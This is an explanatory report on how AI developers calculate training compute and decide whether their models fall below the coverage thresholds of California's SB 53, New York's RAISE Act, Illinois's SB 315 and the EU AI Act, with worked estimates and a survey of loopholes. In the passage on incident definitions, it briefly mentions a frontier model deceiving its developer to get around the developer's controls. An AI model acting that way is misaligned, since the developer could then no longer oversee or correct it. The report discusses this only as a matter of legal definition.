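# Verifying AI developers' claims that their models fall below legal coverage thresholds

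## Compute and revenue thresholds, and who applies them

A coverage threshold is the amount of computation or revenue above which a law's duties apply. California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have each enacted a law on advanced artificial intelligence (AI) with a threshold for the computation used to make a model. The three state laws also put heavier duties on companies with revenue above a set amount. The developer usually decides for itself whether it is above a threshold. It holds the records of its own training runs, and none of the three states checks the computation figure before a model is released.

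### What the laws count

The unit is the FLOP, one floating-point operation: a single arithmetic step, such as a multiplication, on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions. The laws set totals of these steps. (The similar abbreviation FLOPS usually means operations per second, which is a speed.)

A model of the kind these laws address is a very long list of numbers, called weights, that turn an input such as a question into an output such as an answer. Training is the search for good weights. In the first stage, a computer repeatedly feeds the model fragments from a vast body of text, has it predict what comes next, measures the error and adjusts the weights to reduce it slightly. Fine-tuning continues this process on a smaller set of chosen examples, such as questions paired with good answers. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, a program or another model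 scores the attempts, and the computer adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. All of these stages require arithmetic, and a model's training compute is the total number of operations counted towards making it.

The state laws set their compute threshold at 10^26 operations. A chip performing 10^15 operations per second would need about 3,200 years to perform that many. Ten thousand such chips running continuously would take 116 days.

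### Why lawmakers chose compute

Lawmakers worry about what a model could do, such as help someone build a biological weapon or break into computer systems without supervision. But a company needs to know its legal duties before it pays to train a model, and nobody can test the model's capabilities until it exists. Training compute can be estimated earlier. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* reports the European Commission's reasoning that developers allocate computing resources before a large training run, so they can forecast whether they will cross the threshold.

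Compute also tracks cost fairly closely, since chips are priced by the hour. According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's original bill covered models that took both more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million in computing costs. The two thresholds would coincide if the imaginary chip above cost $3.60 an hour.

The thresholds are only loosely linked to capability. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) describes the EU threshold as an initial one, meant to capture the most advanced models, and the Act requires the Commission to amend it when better algorithms or more efficient hardware make that necessary. In the findings of *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), the California Legislature said it wanted to spare smaller companies behind the frontier, but acknowledged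 that their models may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need a separate law.

SB 53 also requires California's Department of Technology to review the definitions every year, with the first review due by 1 January 2027. The department must consider how early a developer can tell that the law covers it, how simple the determination is, and whether outside parties can verify it. A compute threshold lets developers tell early whether they are covered, but it is hard for outside parties to verify because a finished model carries no visible record of the operations used to train it.

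### The definitions

SB 53 defines a foundation model as an AI model "trained on a broad data set", designed for general output and adaptable to many tasks. It defines a frontier model as a foundation model trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes the original training run and later training that the developer applies to an earlier model.

A frontier developer is a person who "has trained, or initiated the training of, a frontier model", and who has used, "or intends to use", that much compute. The law can therefore cover a company before its first large training run is finished. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had gross revenues above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

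The 10^26 figure comes from President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of 2023, which required developers of models above that threshold to report to the federal government. McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements* notes that the state laws mirror the order's threshold. The states kept the number after President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 19 December 2025 and an amendment, agreed with lawmakers, on 27 March 2026, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The amended text drops the $100 million cost test and follows California's definitions nearly word for word. Illinois became the third state with such a law when its governor signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* describes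 it as the first state law to require independent safety audits. The Illinois definition of a frontier developer is slightly narrower as written, since it does not mention the compute a developer intends to use.

| Law | Trigger | Authority | Main duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| **California, SB 53** (in force since January 2026) | More than 10^26 operations; extra duties above $500 million in revenue | Office of Emergency Services receives reports; Attorney General sues | *Every frontier developer:* a transparency report with each new frontier model; incident reports within 15 days. *Large ones also:* a published safety framework; summaries of risk assessments |
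| **New York, RAISE Act as amended** (from 1 January 2027) | As in California, for models developed, deployed or operating in the state | A new office in the Department of Financial Services; Attorney General | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. *Large ones also:* a disclosure statement every two years and a share of the office's costs |
| **Illinois, SB 315** (from 1 January 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028) | As in California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security; Attorney General | As in California, but incident reports within 72 hours. *Large ones also:* a yearly disclosure statement and a yearly independent audit |
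| **European Union, AI Act** (duties since August 2025; fines since August 2026) | More than 10^25 FLOP creates a presumption of "systemic risk"; the Commission can also designate a model; no revenue test | European Commission, through its AI Office | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing; mitigation of systemic risks; reports of serious incidents; cybersecurity |

The European threshold differs from the state thresholds in legal effect as well as in size. In the three states, the compute figure is part of the definition, so a model trained with 9 × 10^25 operations is not a frontier model, however dangerous it is. Under *Article 51*, crossing 10^25 only creates a presumption that a model has "high impact capabilities", and the provider (the EU's word for a developer that puts a model on the market) may try to rebut it. The European Commission can also designate a model below the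 threshold if its capabilities or impact match those of the most advanced models. The Commission describes systemic risk as a risk of large-scale harm from state-of-the-art models, or from others with an equivalent impact.

The EU also has a lower threshold. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a model that generates language, or turns text into images or video, counts as a general-purpose model from roughly 10^23 FLOP. Providers of such models must produce technical documentation, a copyright policy and a public summary of their training data. The duties in the table are additional and come from *Article 55*, reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

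### Self-determination

No agency in California, New York or Illinois licenses the training of frontier models or keeps a register of training runs. The developer adds up its own compute, checks its own accounts and decides whether it is covered, which is called its self-determination. Lawyers advise clients on this basis. The first step in Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* is for companies to assess whether they qualify as a frontier developer or a large frontier developer. Even in the EU, where the provider must notify the Commission once a model crosses the threshold, the process ordinarily starts with the provider's own calculation.

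A developer that concludes it falls outside the law is making a claim of non-coverage. It may state the claim, for instance by announcing that a new model took fewer than 10^26 operations to train, or imply it by releasing the model without a transparency report or an explanation. SB 53 and the New York and Illinois laws do not require such a developer to tell anyone its conclusion or show its calculations.

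In 2027, it will become somewhat easier to notice when a developer has not filed a disclosure statement. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* bars a large frontier developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state without a current statement, and the new office must publish a list of the companies that have filed one. Illinois will keep a similar list. A well-known company's absence from both would be noticeable, but the lists would not show whether the company had too little compute, had too little revenue, or was covered and had not filed.

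### The developer, the model and the incident

In public debate about these laws, people tend to conflate three questions: whether the law covers the developer, whether it covers a particular model, and whether the developer must report a particular incident.

A single model trained with more than 10^26 operations makes its developer a frontier developer, so a company that claims not to be one is making a claim about every model it has ever trained. Whether a model is covered, however, depends on that model's own total. A hypothetical company with $2 billion in yearly revenue trains model A with 3 × 10^26 operations. A year later, it trains a small model B from scratch on text collected from the web, with 4 × 10^25 operations. Model A makes the company a large frontier developer, and it remains one when it releases B. But B is not a frontier model, so the company can release it in California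 without a transparency report and need not apply its published safety framework to it. Releasing B in Europe would carry the full set of systemic-risk duties, unless the company persuaded the Commission otherwise, because B's training compute is four times the European threshold.

Incidents must also meet SB 53's narrow definition of a "critical safety incident," which New York and Illinois copied. The definition covers theft of or tampering with a frontier model's weights, or loss of control of the model, but only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk that has occurred, meaning that a single event of certain listed kinds kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. Finally, it covers a frontier model deceiving its developer to get around the developer's controls, if this happens outside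 a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

So model A could wipe a customer's databases and cause $20 million in damage, and if nobody was hurt and the model had not deceived its developer, the company would owe the state no report. No report would be required if thieves took model B's weights and a death followed, either, because B is below the threshold, and California's law encourages but does not require developers to report incidents with such models. Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) has the same sentence encouraging reports, but New York's act does not.

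A company that says an incident falls outside the law may therefore mean any of these things, and each requires different evidence to check. An investigator needs the compute of all the company's models to check that it is not a frontier developer, but needs only the records behind B to check a statement about B. If the dispute is about the incident, training compute may not matter at all.

California's whistleblower protection binds only frontier developers, but it defines catastrophic risk by reference to foundation models of any size. An employee of a frontier developer who is responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can therefore go to the Attorney General with reasonable cause to think that B poses a catastrophic risk, whatever B's size, and the company may not retaliate.

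### What turns on the answer

SB 53 places fairly light requirements on a company with a frontier model but less than $500 million in revenue. The company must publish a short transparency report with each new frontier model (covering details such as release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions), report critical incidents and refrain from misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A California State Assembly committee's analysis of the bill calls the transparency report "high-level" and notes that the bill prescribes no particular safety standard even for the largest companies, which must explain whether and how they manage catastrophic risks.

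Developers above the revenue threshold have more duties and face heavier penalties. A large frontier developer must write, publish and comply with a framework for managing catastrophic risk. It must also summarise its risk assessments for the public and, where they concern its internal use of its own models, for the state. The main penalty clauses of all three state laws apply only to large frontier developers. The maximum is $1 million per violation in California, while New York and Illinois allow $1 million for the first violation and $3 million for each later one. A smaller frontier developer that fails to publish its transparency report also breaks the law, but those clauses set no fine for this. New York and Illinois add $1,000 for each day that a required disclosure statement is missing or uncorrected. That comes to $365,000 for a full year, which is little for a company with revenue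 above $500 million.

The Illinois audit is the strongest check in the three state laws, but it too depends on the developer's own view of its status, because the developer hires the auditor and will not do so if it has concluded that it is not a large frontier developer. The duty to hire an auditor begins in 2028 or 90 days after a company first qualifies, whichever is later.

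## How training compute is calculated, and how far estimates can err

A developer calculates a model's training compute either from the model's design and the amount of text it processed, or from the number of chips, how long they ran and how heavily they were used. Both methods give approximations because chip drivers, compilers and instruction sets all affect the actual number of operations, as Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025) note in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study by outside experts for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre.

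Estimation error hardly matters for most models. A model estimated at 10^24 operations stays outside the state laws even if the estimate is ten times too low. But honest estimates of the same training run can differ by a factor of two, so for a model between roughly 5 × 10^25 and 2 × 10^26 operations, the choice of method and inputs can determine whether a state law applies.

The two methods are standard. The annex to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) and the study by Erben and colleagues both describe them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium of AI developers, outlines them in its guidance, the *Issue Brief*. The three documents differ on how precise the result must be.

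### Calculating from the architecture

Language models process text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In the forward pass, when the model makes its prediction, the computer multiplies each parameter (also called a weight) by an incoming number and adds the product to a running sum. That takes 2 operations per parameter for every token.

In the backward pass, the computer starts from the error in the prediction and works back through the model's layers. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the parameters, so that it can adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, so that it can continue to the layer before. Each calculation takes another multiplication and addition per parameter, which makes 4 operations. With the 2 from the forward pass, the total is 6:

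training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens

Active parameters are the ones the model uses for a given token, which may be all of them or a small share, depending on the design.

Take a hypothetical model C with 200 billion active parameters, trained on 60 trillion tokens:

6 × (2 × 10^11) × (6 × 10^13) = 7.2 × 10^25 operations

This is 28% below the state threshold and about seven times the European one. It is nearly twice the 3.8 × 10^25 that Erben and colleagues calculate for Llama 3.1 405B, a model Meta released in 2024.

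The 6 in the formula above depends on counting a multiplication and the addition that follows it as two operations. Modern chips perform both in a single instruction, and some authors count the pair as one operation. According to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP* (2026), a technical guide to compute accounting, this difference is the most common reason papers disagree by a factor of two. Chip makers count the pair as two operations when they state a chip's speed. A developer that counted it as one would halve its total. The phrase "integer or floating-point operations" in the state laws does not expressly forbid this, but it would be hard to defend because it departs from both the chip makers' data sheets and the Commission's formula.

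### Calculating from the hardware

The other method needs no knowledge of the model:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

A chip's peak speed is the number of operations per second that its maker says it could perform under ideal conditions. Utilisation is the share of this speed that the training run achieves.

Suppose the developer trains model C on 25,000 chips, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. (Nvidia's H100, a common training chip, has a peak of 9.89 × 10^14 for 16-bit numbers.) At 40% utilisation, the cluster performs 10^19 operations per second, so it takes 7.2 million seconds (2,000 hours, or about 83 days) to perform 7.2 × 10^25 operations. Running 25,000 chips for 2,000 hours uses 50 million chip-hours.

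The two formulas agree here because the example assumes the right utilisation. Someone who had only a cloud bill for 50 million chip-hours would have to guess the utilisation. At 50%, the bill implies 9 × 10^25 operations, and at 56% it implies 1.008 × 10^26, just over the state threshold. Erben and colleagues put the usual range for language models at 20% to 60%, which here gives 3.6 × 10^25 to 1.08 × 10^26 operations, so the chip-hours alone cannot establish whether the model is above or below the threshold.

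The record gives a firm upper limit on compute because no run can exceed 100% utilisation. A developer that used fewer than about 28 million chip-hours on such chips therefore cannot have performed 10^26 operations.

Utilisation varies so widely because chips spend much of a run waiting for data from their own memory or for results from other chips. A large model does not fit on one chip, so developers often arrange chips like an assembly line, with each group holding some of the model's layers. The later groups are idle until the first batch of data reaches them, and the earlier groups are idle at the end. With p groups and m batches in each training step, the idle share is (p − 1)/(p + m − 1), so with 8 groups and 32 batches the chips are idle 18% of the time. A skilled engineering team can recover some of this lost time, so two developers with identical clusters and bills may have done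 quite different amounts of training.

Engineers also define utilisation in more than one way. Model FLOP utilisation (MFU) counts only the operations that the architecture formula requires. Hardware FLOP utilisation (HFU) counts every operation the chips execute, including repeated ones.

The hardware formula provides an independent check on the architecture formula only if the utilisation figure comes from measurements on the chips. A developer ordinarily calculates model FLOP utilisation (MFU) by multiplying 6 by the number of parameters and by the tokens processed per second, then dividing by the cluster's peak speed. If it puts that percentage into the hardware formula, it gets the architecture formula's answer back, including any mistake in the parameter or token count.

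### How one model can produce several totals

The table below changes one input at a time in the calculation for model C. Some changes are plain mistakes, while others are choices a careful developer could defend.

| Change | Result for model C | Standing |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.2 × 10^25 | Baseline |
| Use total parameters, if the model has 2 trillion and activates 200 billion | 7.2 × 10^26 | Mistake |
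| Count only distinct text, if the model read 15 trillion tokens four times | 1.8 × 10^25 | Mistake |
| Include a full recomputation of activations | 9.6 × 10^25 | European Commission and Frontier Model Forum leave it out; state laws are silent |
| Assume the chip's 16-bit speed, if the run used 8-bit numbers | 3.6 × 10^25 | Mistake |
| Add the cost of attention, in the same proportion as for Llama 3.1 405B | 7.7 × 10^25 | More accurate |
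| Count a 100-day reservation of the cluster at 40% utilisation | 8.6 × 10^25 | Mistake, if training took 83 days |

**Total and active parameters.** A mixture-of-experts model contains many parallel blocks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, has 671 billion parameters but uses 37 billion for each token. Putting the total into the formula would overstate its training compute by a factor of 18. Outsiders who know only a model's total size can easily make this mistake, but developers have no incentive to, since it raises their figure. The Commission's version of the formula uses total parameters, but the Commission offers it only for dense models, which use every parameter for every token.

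**Repeated data.** Developers often train a model on the same text several times, and each pass uses as much compute as the first. The formula therefore requires the total number of tokens processed, which can be far larger than the dataset. That number should come from the training logs rather than a published dataset size. One of the Commission's worked examples is a model with 2.6 billion parameters trained on 61 billion tokens 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion tokens. Its training compute is about 1.5 × 10^23 operations, above the level at which the Commission generally treats a language model as general-purpose. Counting the text only once would give less than 10^21.

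**Recomputed activations.** The backward pass uses activations, the intermediate results of the forward pass. Storing them takes a lot of memory, so developers often discard some and recompute them when needed. Recomputing all of them adds a second forward pass, which raises the total from 6 to 8 operations per parameter per token, an increase of one third.

Some would leave recomputation out of the total because it saves memory without improving the model's abilities, so two developers could train identical models, one with recomputation and one without. The argument for counting it is that the chips performed those operations to train the model, and measurements on the chips will normally include them. If model C's developer recomputed everything, an MFU of 40% would correspond to an HFU of 53%, and the developer could honestly report either figure as the chips' utilization.

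**Number precision and peak speed.** Computers can store a number in 32, 16 or 8 bits, among other formats, and each halving of the bits roughly doubles a chip's peak speed. The Commission, the Frontier Model Forum and Erben and colleagues all count an operation the same at any precision. Precision therefore affects only the hardware formula, which must use the peak speed for the run's format. Many runs mix formats. When two jobs with different formats share a chip, monitoring tools cannot separate their utilisation, so Erben and colleagues recommend using the peak speed for the smallest format, which tends to overstate the total.

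Erben and colleagues depart from equal counting in one case. They suggest that the 6 in the formula could fall to as little as 0.16 for BitNet, an experimental type of model that stores each weight in about one bit and replaces most multiplications with additions. But they derive this figure by comparing energy use, and additions are still operations. For a model of model C's size, using 0.16 would give an estimate below 2 × 10^24 operations. A developer could not easily reconcile that estimate with a law that counts integer and floating-point operations alike.

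The architecture formula underestimates the compute used on long passages. In a transformer, the usual design for language models, a step called attention compares each token with the earlier tokens in the same passage. The formula misses these comparisons because they use no parameters, and the compute they need grows with the square of the passage's length. As a rule of thumb, they add little while the passage is much shorter than twelve times the model's width, which is the length of the list of numbers that represents each token. For a width of 16,000, twelve times the width is about 190,000 tokens. With passages of a million tokens, attention becomes the largest use of compute, according to *FLOP, FLOPs, FLOPS, IsoFLOP*.

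Llama 3.1 405B is an ordinary example of this error. Meta trained it mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens, with around 5% of training on passages of 131,000. A detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7% more than the simple formula gives. The same percentage difference would raise another model's estimate from 9.5 × 10^25 to just over 10^26.

A footnote in the Commission's guidelines is meant to identify models for which the compute used by attention is negligible, but it compares one twelfth of the passage length with the model's number of parameters instead of its width. Practically every language model passes that test, so it doesn't identify cases where long passages make the simple formula underestimate compute.

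**Downtime and restarts.** Chips in large clusters fail often. During the training of Llama 3, a failure occurred about every three hours, yet Erben and colleagues cite an estimate that this reduced utilisation by only about 1%. Bigger errors arise when the duration and the utilisation cover different periods. A developer might reserve a cluster for 100 days, train for 83 and measure utilisation only while training. Multiplying that utilisation by the full reservation would count 17 days without training as training days. The total will be too low if the developer includes long idle periods in the average utilisation but multiplies it by training days alone.

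### What official and industry guidance prescribes

The Commission's guidelines are not binding, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them, according to *EU AI Act unpacked #27*, a commentary by the law firm Freshfields. The guidelines let the provider choose its estimation method, as long as its best judgement is that the estimate is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document the method, assumptions and uncertainties.

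The 30% margin sets how accurate an estimate must be and does not change the threshold. If a provider reports 8 × 10^24 operations, 20% below the European threshold, the true total may be as high as 1.04 × 10^25 and the estimate would still meet the standard. An estimate between about 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 can therefore meet the standard without establishing whether the model is above or below the threshold. The Commission explains the margin partly by saying that compute is hard to estimate before training ends, but it does not ask for a more accurate estimate afterwards.

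The margin would still limit a provider's choice of utilisation figure in the hardware formula. If model C's true total were 1.008 × 10^26, a report of 7.2 × 10^25 would fall outside the margin, because the true total would be 40% higher than the reported one. A provider would therefore need some reason to believe that its utilisation was 40%, rather than just picking that figure from the normal range.

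The Commission has had to guess utilisation too. In an example based on an image generator, it knows only that the developer used 200,000 chip-hours, so it assumes 50% utilisation and gets about 10^23 operations, the approximate lower limit for a general-purpose model. At 45%, the result would be 9.7 × 10^22, just under that limit. The assumption is harmless in an illustration, but in a close case it can determine which side of a threshold a model falls on.

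Erben and colleagues propose a stricter procedure, which is their own view and not the Commission's. Developers would report a figure from each formula, and the regulator would compare the geometric mean of the two (the square root of their product) with the threshold. The study's annex uses the harmonic mean instead, but the two averages are almost the same for figures this close together.

The proposal is based on 23 models whose developers had disclosed enough for both calculations. The results differed by a factor of 1.4 on average, with considerable spread. In earlier work cited in the proposal, the methods differed by at most a factor of two, even though some inputs were guesses. The sample may make the methods look better than they are, since developers who publish their parameters, tokens, chips and training times have probably kept good records. Even so, a factor of 1.4 means that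 one method could give 7.2 × 10^25 where the other gives 10^26.

Reporting both figures makes a large error easier to spot, but averaging them is harder to justify near a legal threshold. If one calculation gives 7.2 × 10^25 and the other 1.008 × 10^26, the geometric mean is 8.5 × 10^25, so the model would fall below the threshold even though one estimate is above it. The average doesn't show whether the higher figure includes recomputation, which arguably should not count, or whether the lower one omits tokens that should. Someone has to find the cause of the gap, and Erben and colleagues recommend a more detailed calculation when the gap is large.

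| | European Commission | Erben and colleagues | Frontier Model Forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Method** | Either formula | Both, then the average | Either; the architecture formula is often preferable |
| **Hardware formula** | Peak speed × average utilisation | The same, with utilisation logs | Peak speed alone |
| **Tolerance** | Overall estimate within 30% | Minor operations, up to 20% of the total, exempt from detailed tracking | Approximations that change the total by less than 5% |

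The percentages in the last row measure different things. The Forum's 5% applies to shortcuts in the arithmetic, such as ignoring the small part of a mixture-of-experts model that chooses which experts to use. It is not a limit on the error in the whole estimate. The 20% in the study by Erben and colleagues applies to operations that a developer may leave out of its detailed accounts unless the regulator asks for them. If the developer also left these operations out of the total, it could report 9.6 × 10^25 operations for a model trained with 1.2 × 10^26.

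Erben and colleagues argue that this latitude is acceptable because compute thresholds work on the scale of factors of ten, so a doubling matters little. That argument is reasonable if the aim is to find the most advanced models in a given year, but it is less persuasive for the state laws, which have a strict cut-off at 10^26.

The Forum's hardware method leaves out utilisation. For model C, it would give 1.8 × 10^26, far above both formulas' normal result. The Forum suggests that firms may use such a figure for an initial assessment and turn to a more precise method if the result warrants it. If the chip-hours and peak speed are right, the initial figure can wrongly place a model above the threshold but not below it.

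The Forum favours the architecture formula for its precision. Erben and colleagues lean towards the hardware formula for regulation, because it works for any training technique and does not require a developer to reveal the model's design or the size of its dataset. But the hardware formula counts everything the chips did as one total. If a law counts some activities and not others, as the next two sections describe, a developer that ran both on the same chips needs other records to separate them.

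### The state laws name no method

The California Legislature set a threshold in operations in SB 53 but gave no formula for counting them, no margin of error, and no rule on recomputation or utilisation. New York and Illinois copied the definition with the same omissions. A developer can use either formula, and the definition does not require it to record which one it used or why.

This silence could determine whether model C counts as a frontier model. On the simple formula, the model is 28% below the threshold. Suppose its developer recomputed all activations and trained on long passages in the same proportion as Meta did. Adding 7% for attention and then a third for recomputation brings the total to about 1.03 × 10^26. Because all of those operations took place on the developer's chips during training, a literal reader of SB 53 could conclude that model C is a frontier model. A reader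 who followed the Commission or the Forum would leave out the recomputation and arrive at 7.7 × 10^25. The second reading follows established practice, but no state has adopted it.

The state definitions have no margin for estimation error, so a developer whose true total is 1.01 × 10^26 has trained a frontier model even if it carefully estimated 9.5 × 10^25. Good faith might affect how an attorney general treats the case, but it does not change the definition. A developer whose true total is 9 × 10^25 is outside the law, even if its method was sloppy. Anyone who contests a claim of non-coverage therefore has to show that the true total was above the threshold, not just that the developer's method was poor.

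A developer near the threshold can also run several calculations and report the result it prefers. It might use the architecture formula without the attention correction, or take a utilisation figure from a slow week of training. Each choice may look ordinary by itself. To guard against this, a developer could fix its method before training begins, measure utilisation over the whole run and explain any gap between the two formulas. If the plausible range still included 10^26, it would be safest to treat the model as a frontier model. None of the three definitions requires these steps.

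Developers may have to estimate compute before training, because the California and New York definitions also cover a developer that intends to use more than 10^26 operations. At that stage, the architecture formula needs only the planned parameters and tokens, while the hardware formula needs a forecast of utilisation. Erben and colleagues describe estimates made 3 to 12 months before training as very uncertain and those made in the last two weeks as reliable, once the developer has tested the design on smaller runs and committed its chips. Plans can still change during training. If model C kept improving and its developer extended the run from 60 trillion tokens to 84 trillion, the total would pass 10^26 even on the simple formula.

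## Fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and training in stages

After a model's first training run, most developers fine-tune it and put it through reinforcement learning before releasing it, and they often keep training it after release. If each stage counted separately, a developer could stay below any threshold by splitting the work into enough stages.

California's SB 53 therefore applies its threshold to cumulative compute, which is the total used for the original training run and for "any subsequent fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, or other ..." that "the developer applies to a preceding foundation model". The New York and Illinois laws have the same rule, according to Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) and Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*.

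Nelson Mullins' *California SB 53*, a compliance guide, advises companies to list every foundation model they have trained, fine-tuned or modified and to estimate the cumulative compute of each. To make those estimates, a company has to decide which training runs belong to which model.

### The loophole in the 2023 order

President Biden's 2023 executive order did not specify whether fine-tuning counted towards its threshold of 10^26 operations. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) describes how a developer could exploit this. A developer with a model below the threshold may want a more capable one, but training it from scratch would exceed the threshold and trigger the order's reporting duties. The developer could instead continue training the old model on general-purpose data, keep that stage below 10^26 operations too, and report nothing,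 even though the two stages together exceed the threshold.

Pistillo and Villalobos proposed that regulators count fine-tuning only when it exceeds 15% of the compute used to train the original model, "in one instance or in the aggregate", so that a developer could not avoid the 15% threshold by splitting one large stage into many small ones. They excluded smaller amounts because fine-tuning usually takes less than 1% of the compute of the original training run, and because at the end of 2024 the model-sharing site Hugging Face listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models alone.

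They derived the 15% from a scaling law, an empirical formula that relates a model's compute to its error in predicting text. In the data they used, from a 2022 study of language models known as *Chinchilla*, the error varied by about 1% from noise alone. They therefore took a 2% reduction as the smallest reliable sign of improvement and calculated how much extra compute it requires:

0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144

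That is 14.4% more compute, which they rounded up.

SB 53 counts later training even if the starting model was below the threshold. This closes a loophole that California's earlier bill, SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have left open. According to Pistillo and Villalobos, SB 1047 covered fine-tuning with 3 × 10^25 operations or more, but only if the starting model was already above 10^26.

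SB 53 also goes further than their proposal, since it has no 15% minimum for fine-tuning. If a developer used 9 × 10^25 operations for a first run and 1.3 × 10^25 (about 14% as many) for fine-tuning, the total of 1.03 × 10^26 would be above California's threshold. Under the 15% rule, the fine-tuning would not count and the model would stay below the threshold.

### The reinforcement-learning stage

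Model C has 200 billion active parameters and took 7.2 × 10^25 operations to train. Suppose its developer now applies reinforcement learning, and the model generates 12.5 trillion tokens of rollouts, which are scored attempts at tasks.

Generating a token takes one forward pass, or 2 operations per active parameter. Updating the model on that token takes the usual 6:

generating rollouts: 2 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 0.5 × 10^25

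updating the model: 6 × (2 × 10^11) × (1.25 × 10^13) = 1.5 × 10^25

If both count, this stage adds 2 × 10^25 operations and model C's cumulative compute is 9.2 × 10^25. If only the updates count, the total is 8.7 × 10^25.

SB 53 includes "computing for" reinforcement learning, which most naturally covers rollouts, since the method cannot work without them. A developer might argue that generating text is using a model rather than training it. Erben and colleagues propose a test that favours counting rollouts, because it includes any computation that directly updates the final model's parameters or creates training inputs specific to the model in its current state.

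AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's 2017 Go-playing system, learned by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations and updating the model on that move took about 10^11, so counting only the updates would miss more than 99% of the compute.

Developers often discard many of the rollouts they generate. Suppose model C generated 50 trillion tokens of rollouts and its developer trained on the best 12.5 trillion. Generating all of them would take 2 × 10^25 operations, compared with 0.5 × 10^25 for the ones used in training, and would bring the cumulative total to 1.07 × 10^26, above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would allow a developer to leave out computation whose outputs never feed into an update, which brings the total back to 9.2 × 10^25. But the developer had to generate and score the discarded rollouts to find the best ones. The state laws have no rule on whether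 to count them.

Some training methods also run each example through a frozen earlier copy of the model to keep the new version from drifting too far from it. This adds a forward pass, which Erben and colleagues count for one such method. For model C's 12.5 trillion tokens, the extra pass would add 0.5 × 10^25, bringing the total to 9.7 × 10^25.

Before reinforcement learning, the estimate for model C was 7.2 × 10^25. If the true figure had been 30% higher, it would have been 9.4 × 10^25, still below the threshold. After reinforcement learning, the estimate is 9.2 × 10^25, and a 30% error in either direction gives a range from 6.4 × 10^25 to 1.2 × 10^26, which spans the threshold. Model C would now count as a frontier model if the true figure were 9% above the estimate.

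Operations also count equally towards the threshold, although some add more capability than others. Reasoning training is a later stage that teaches a model to work through problems. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, argued in an article written with Google DeepMind staff that this stage adds more capability per operation than further first-stage training. It compared OpenAI's GPT-4o with o1, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on GPT-4o. o1 scored 77% on a set of difficult science questions, up from GPT-4o's 48%, and 95% on hard mathematics problems, up from 50%. The extra training likely took less than 10% of GPT-4o's first-stage compute.

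That comparison depends on Epoch AI's guesses about the two models' relationship and their compute. o1 also spends longer on each answer, so training does not explain the whole gain. In Epoch AI's other example, which is better documented, reinforcement learning raised the score of DeepSeek's R1-Zero on a mathematics competition from 10% to 71%, using about a fifth as much compute as the first stage.

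These models date from 2024 and early 2025. At the time, Epoch AI estimated that compute for reasoning training was growing roughly tenfold every three to five months, and thought it could soon make up most of the total. If later training remains more productive, model C, at 9.2 × 10^25 operations, could be more capable than a model that used 1.01 × 10^26 for first-stage training alone, but only the latter would count as a frontier model.

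### "Material" modifications and updates after release

The Legislature did not define "material". Because it wrote "other material modifications", a developer could argue that fine-tuning and reinforcement learning are examples of material modifications, so they count only when they are material. The word "any" before "subsequent fine-tuning" supports a broader reading, under which all fine-tuning and reinforcement learning count and "material" limits only other kinds of change.

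It is also unclear whether a modification is material because of the compute it used or because of its effect. A short fine-tuning run that removes a model's refusals to help with weapons could matter a lot but would add almost nothing to the total compute. The 15% that Pistillo and Villalobos propose might serve as a compute-based test, but it comes from a formula for first-stage training. If Epoch AI is right about o1, a reasoning stage below 15% can change a model profoundly. Pistillo and Villalobos also cite a technique that greatly improved a model's performance with 0.1% to 1% of its first-stage compute.

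One small modification rarely affects whether a model is above the threshold, but a series of them can. Suppose model C's developer uses 9.2 × 10^25 operations to train it before release and then updates it every month, using 8 × 10^23 operations each time, or less than 1% of the total. If every update counts, the tenth brings the total to exactly 10^26 and the eleventh puts the model above the threshold. If updates of this size are immaterial, model C can stay below the threshold indefinitely.

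The total also depends on which weights each update starts from. If the developer starts from the previous month's weights, the compute accumulates. If it starts from the original release each time, every version has a total of 9.28 × 10^25 and none becomes a frontier model. Customers would see the same version numbers in both cases, so an investigator would need records of each run's starting weights.

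SB 53 does not stop the count when a model is released. The EU's AI Act is less clear on its own. Recital 111 refers to computation for activities meant to improve the model's capabilities "prior to deployment", which a provider might cite to leave out later updates. But the European Commission's guidelines treat a provider's further development of a model as part of the same model's life cycle, whether before or after release.

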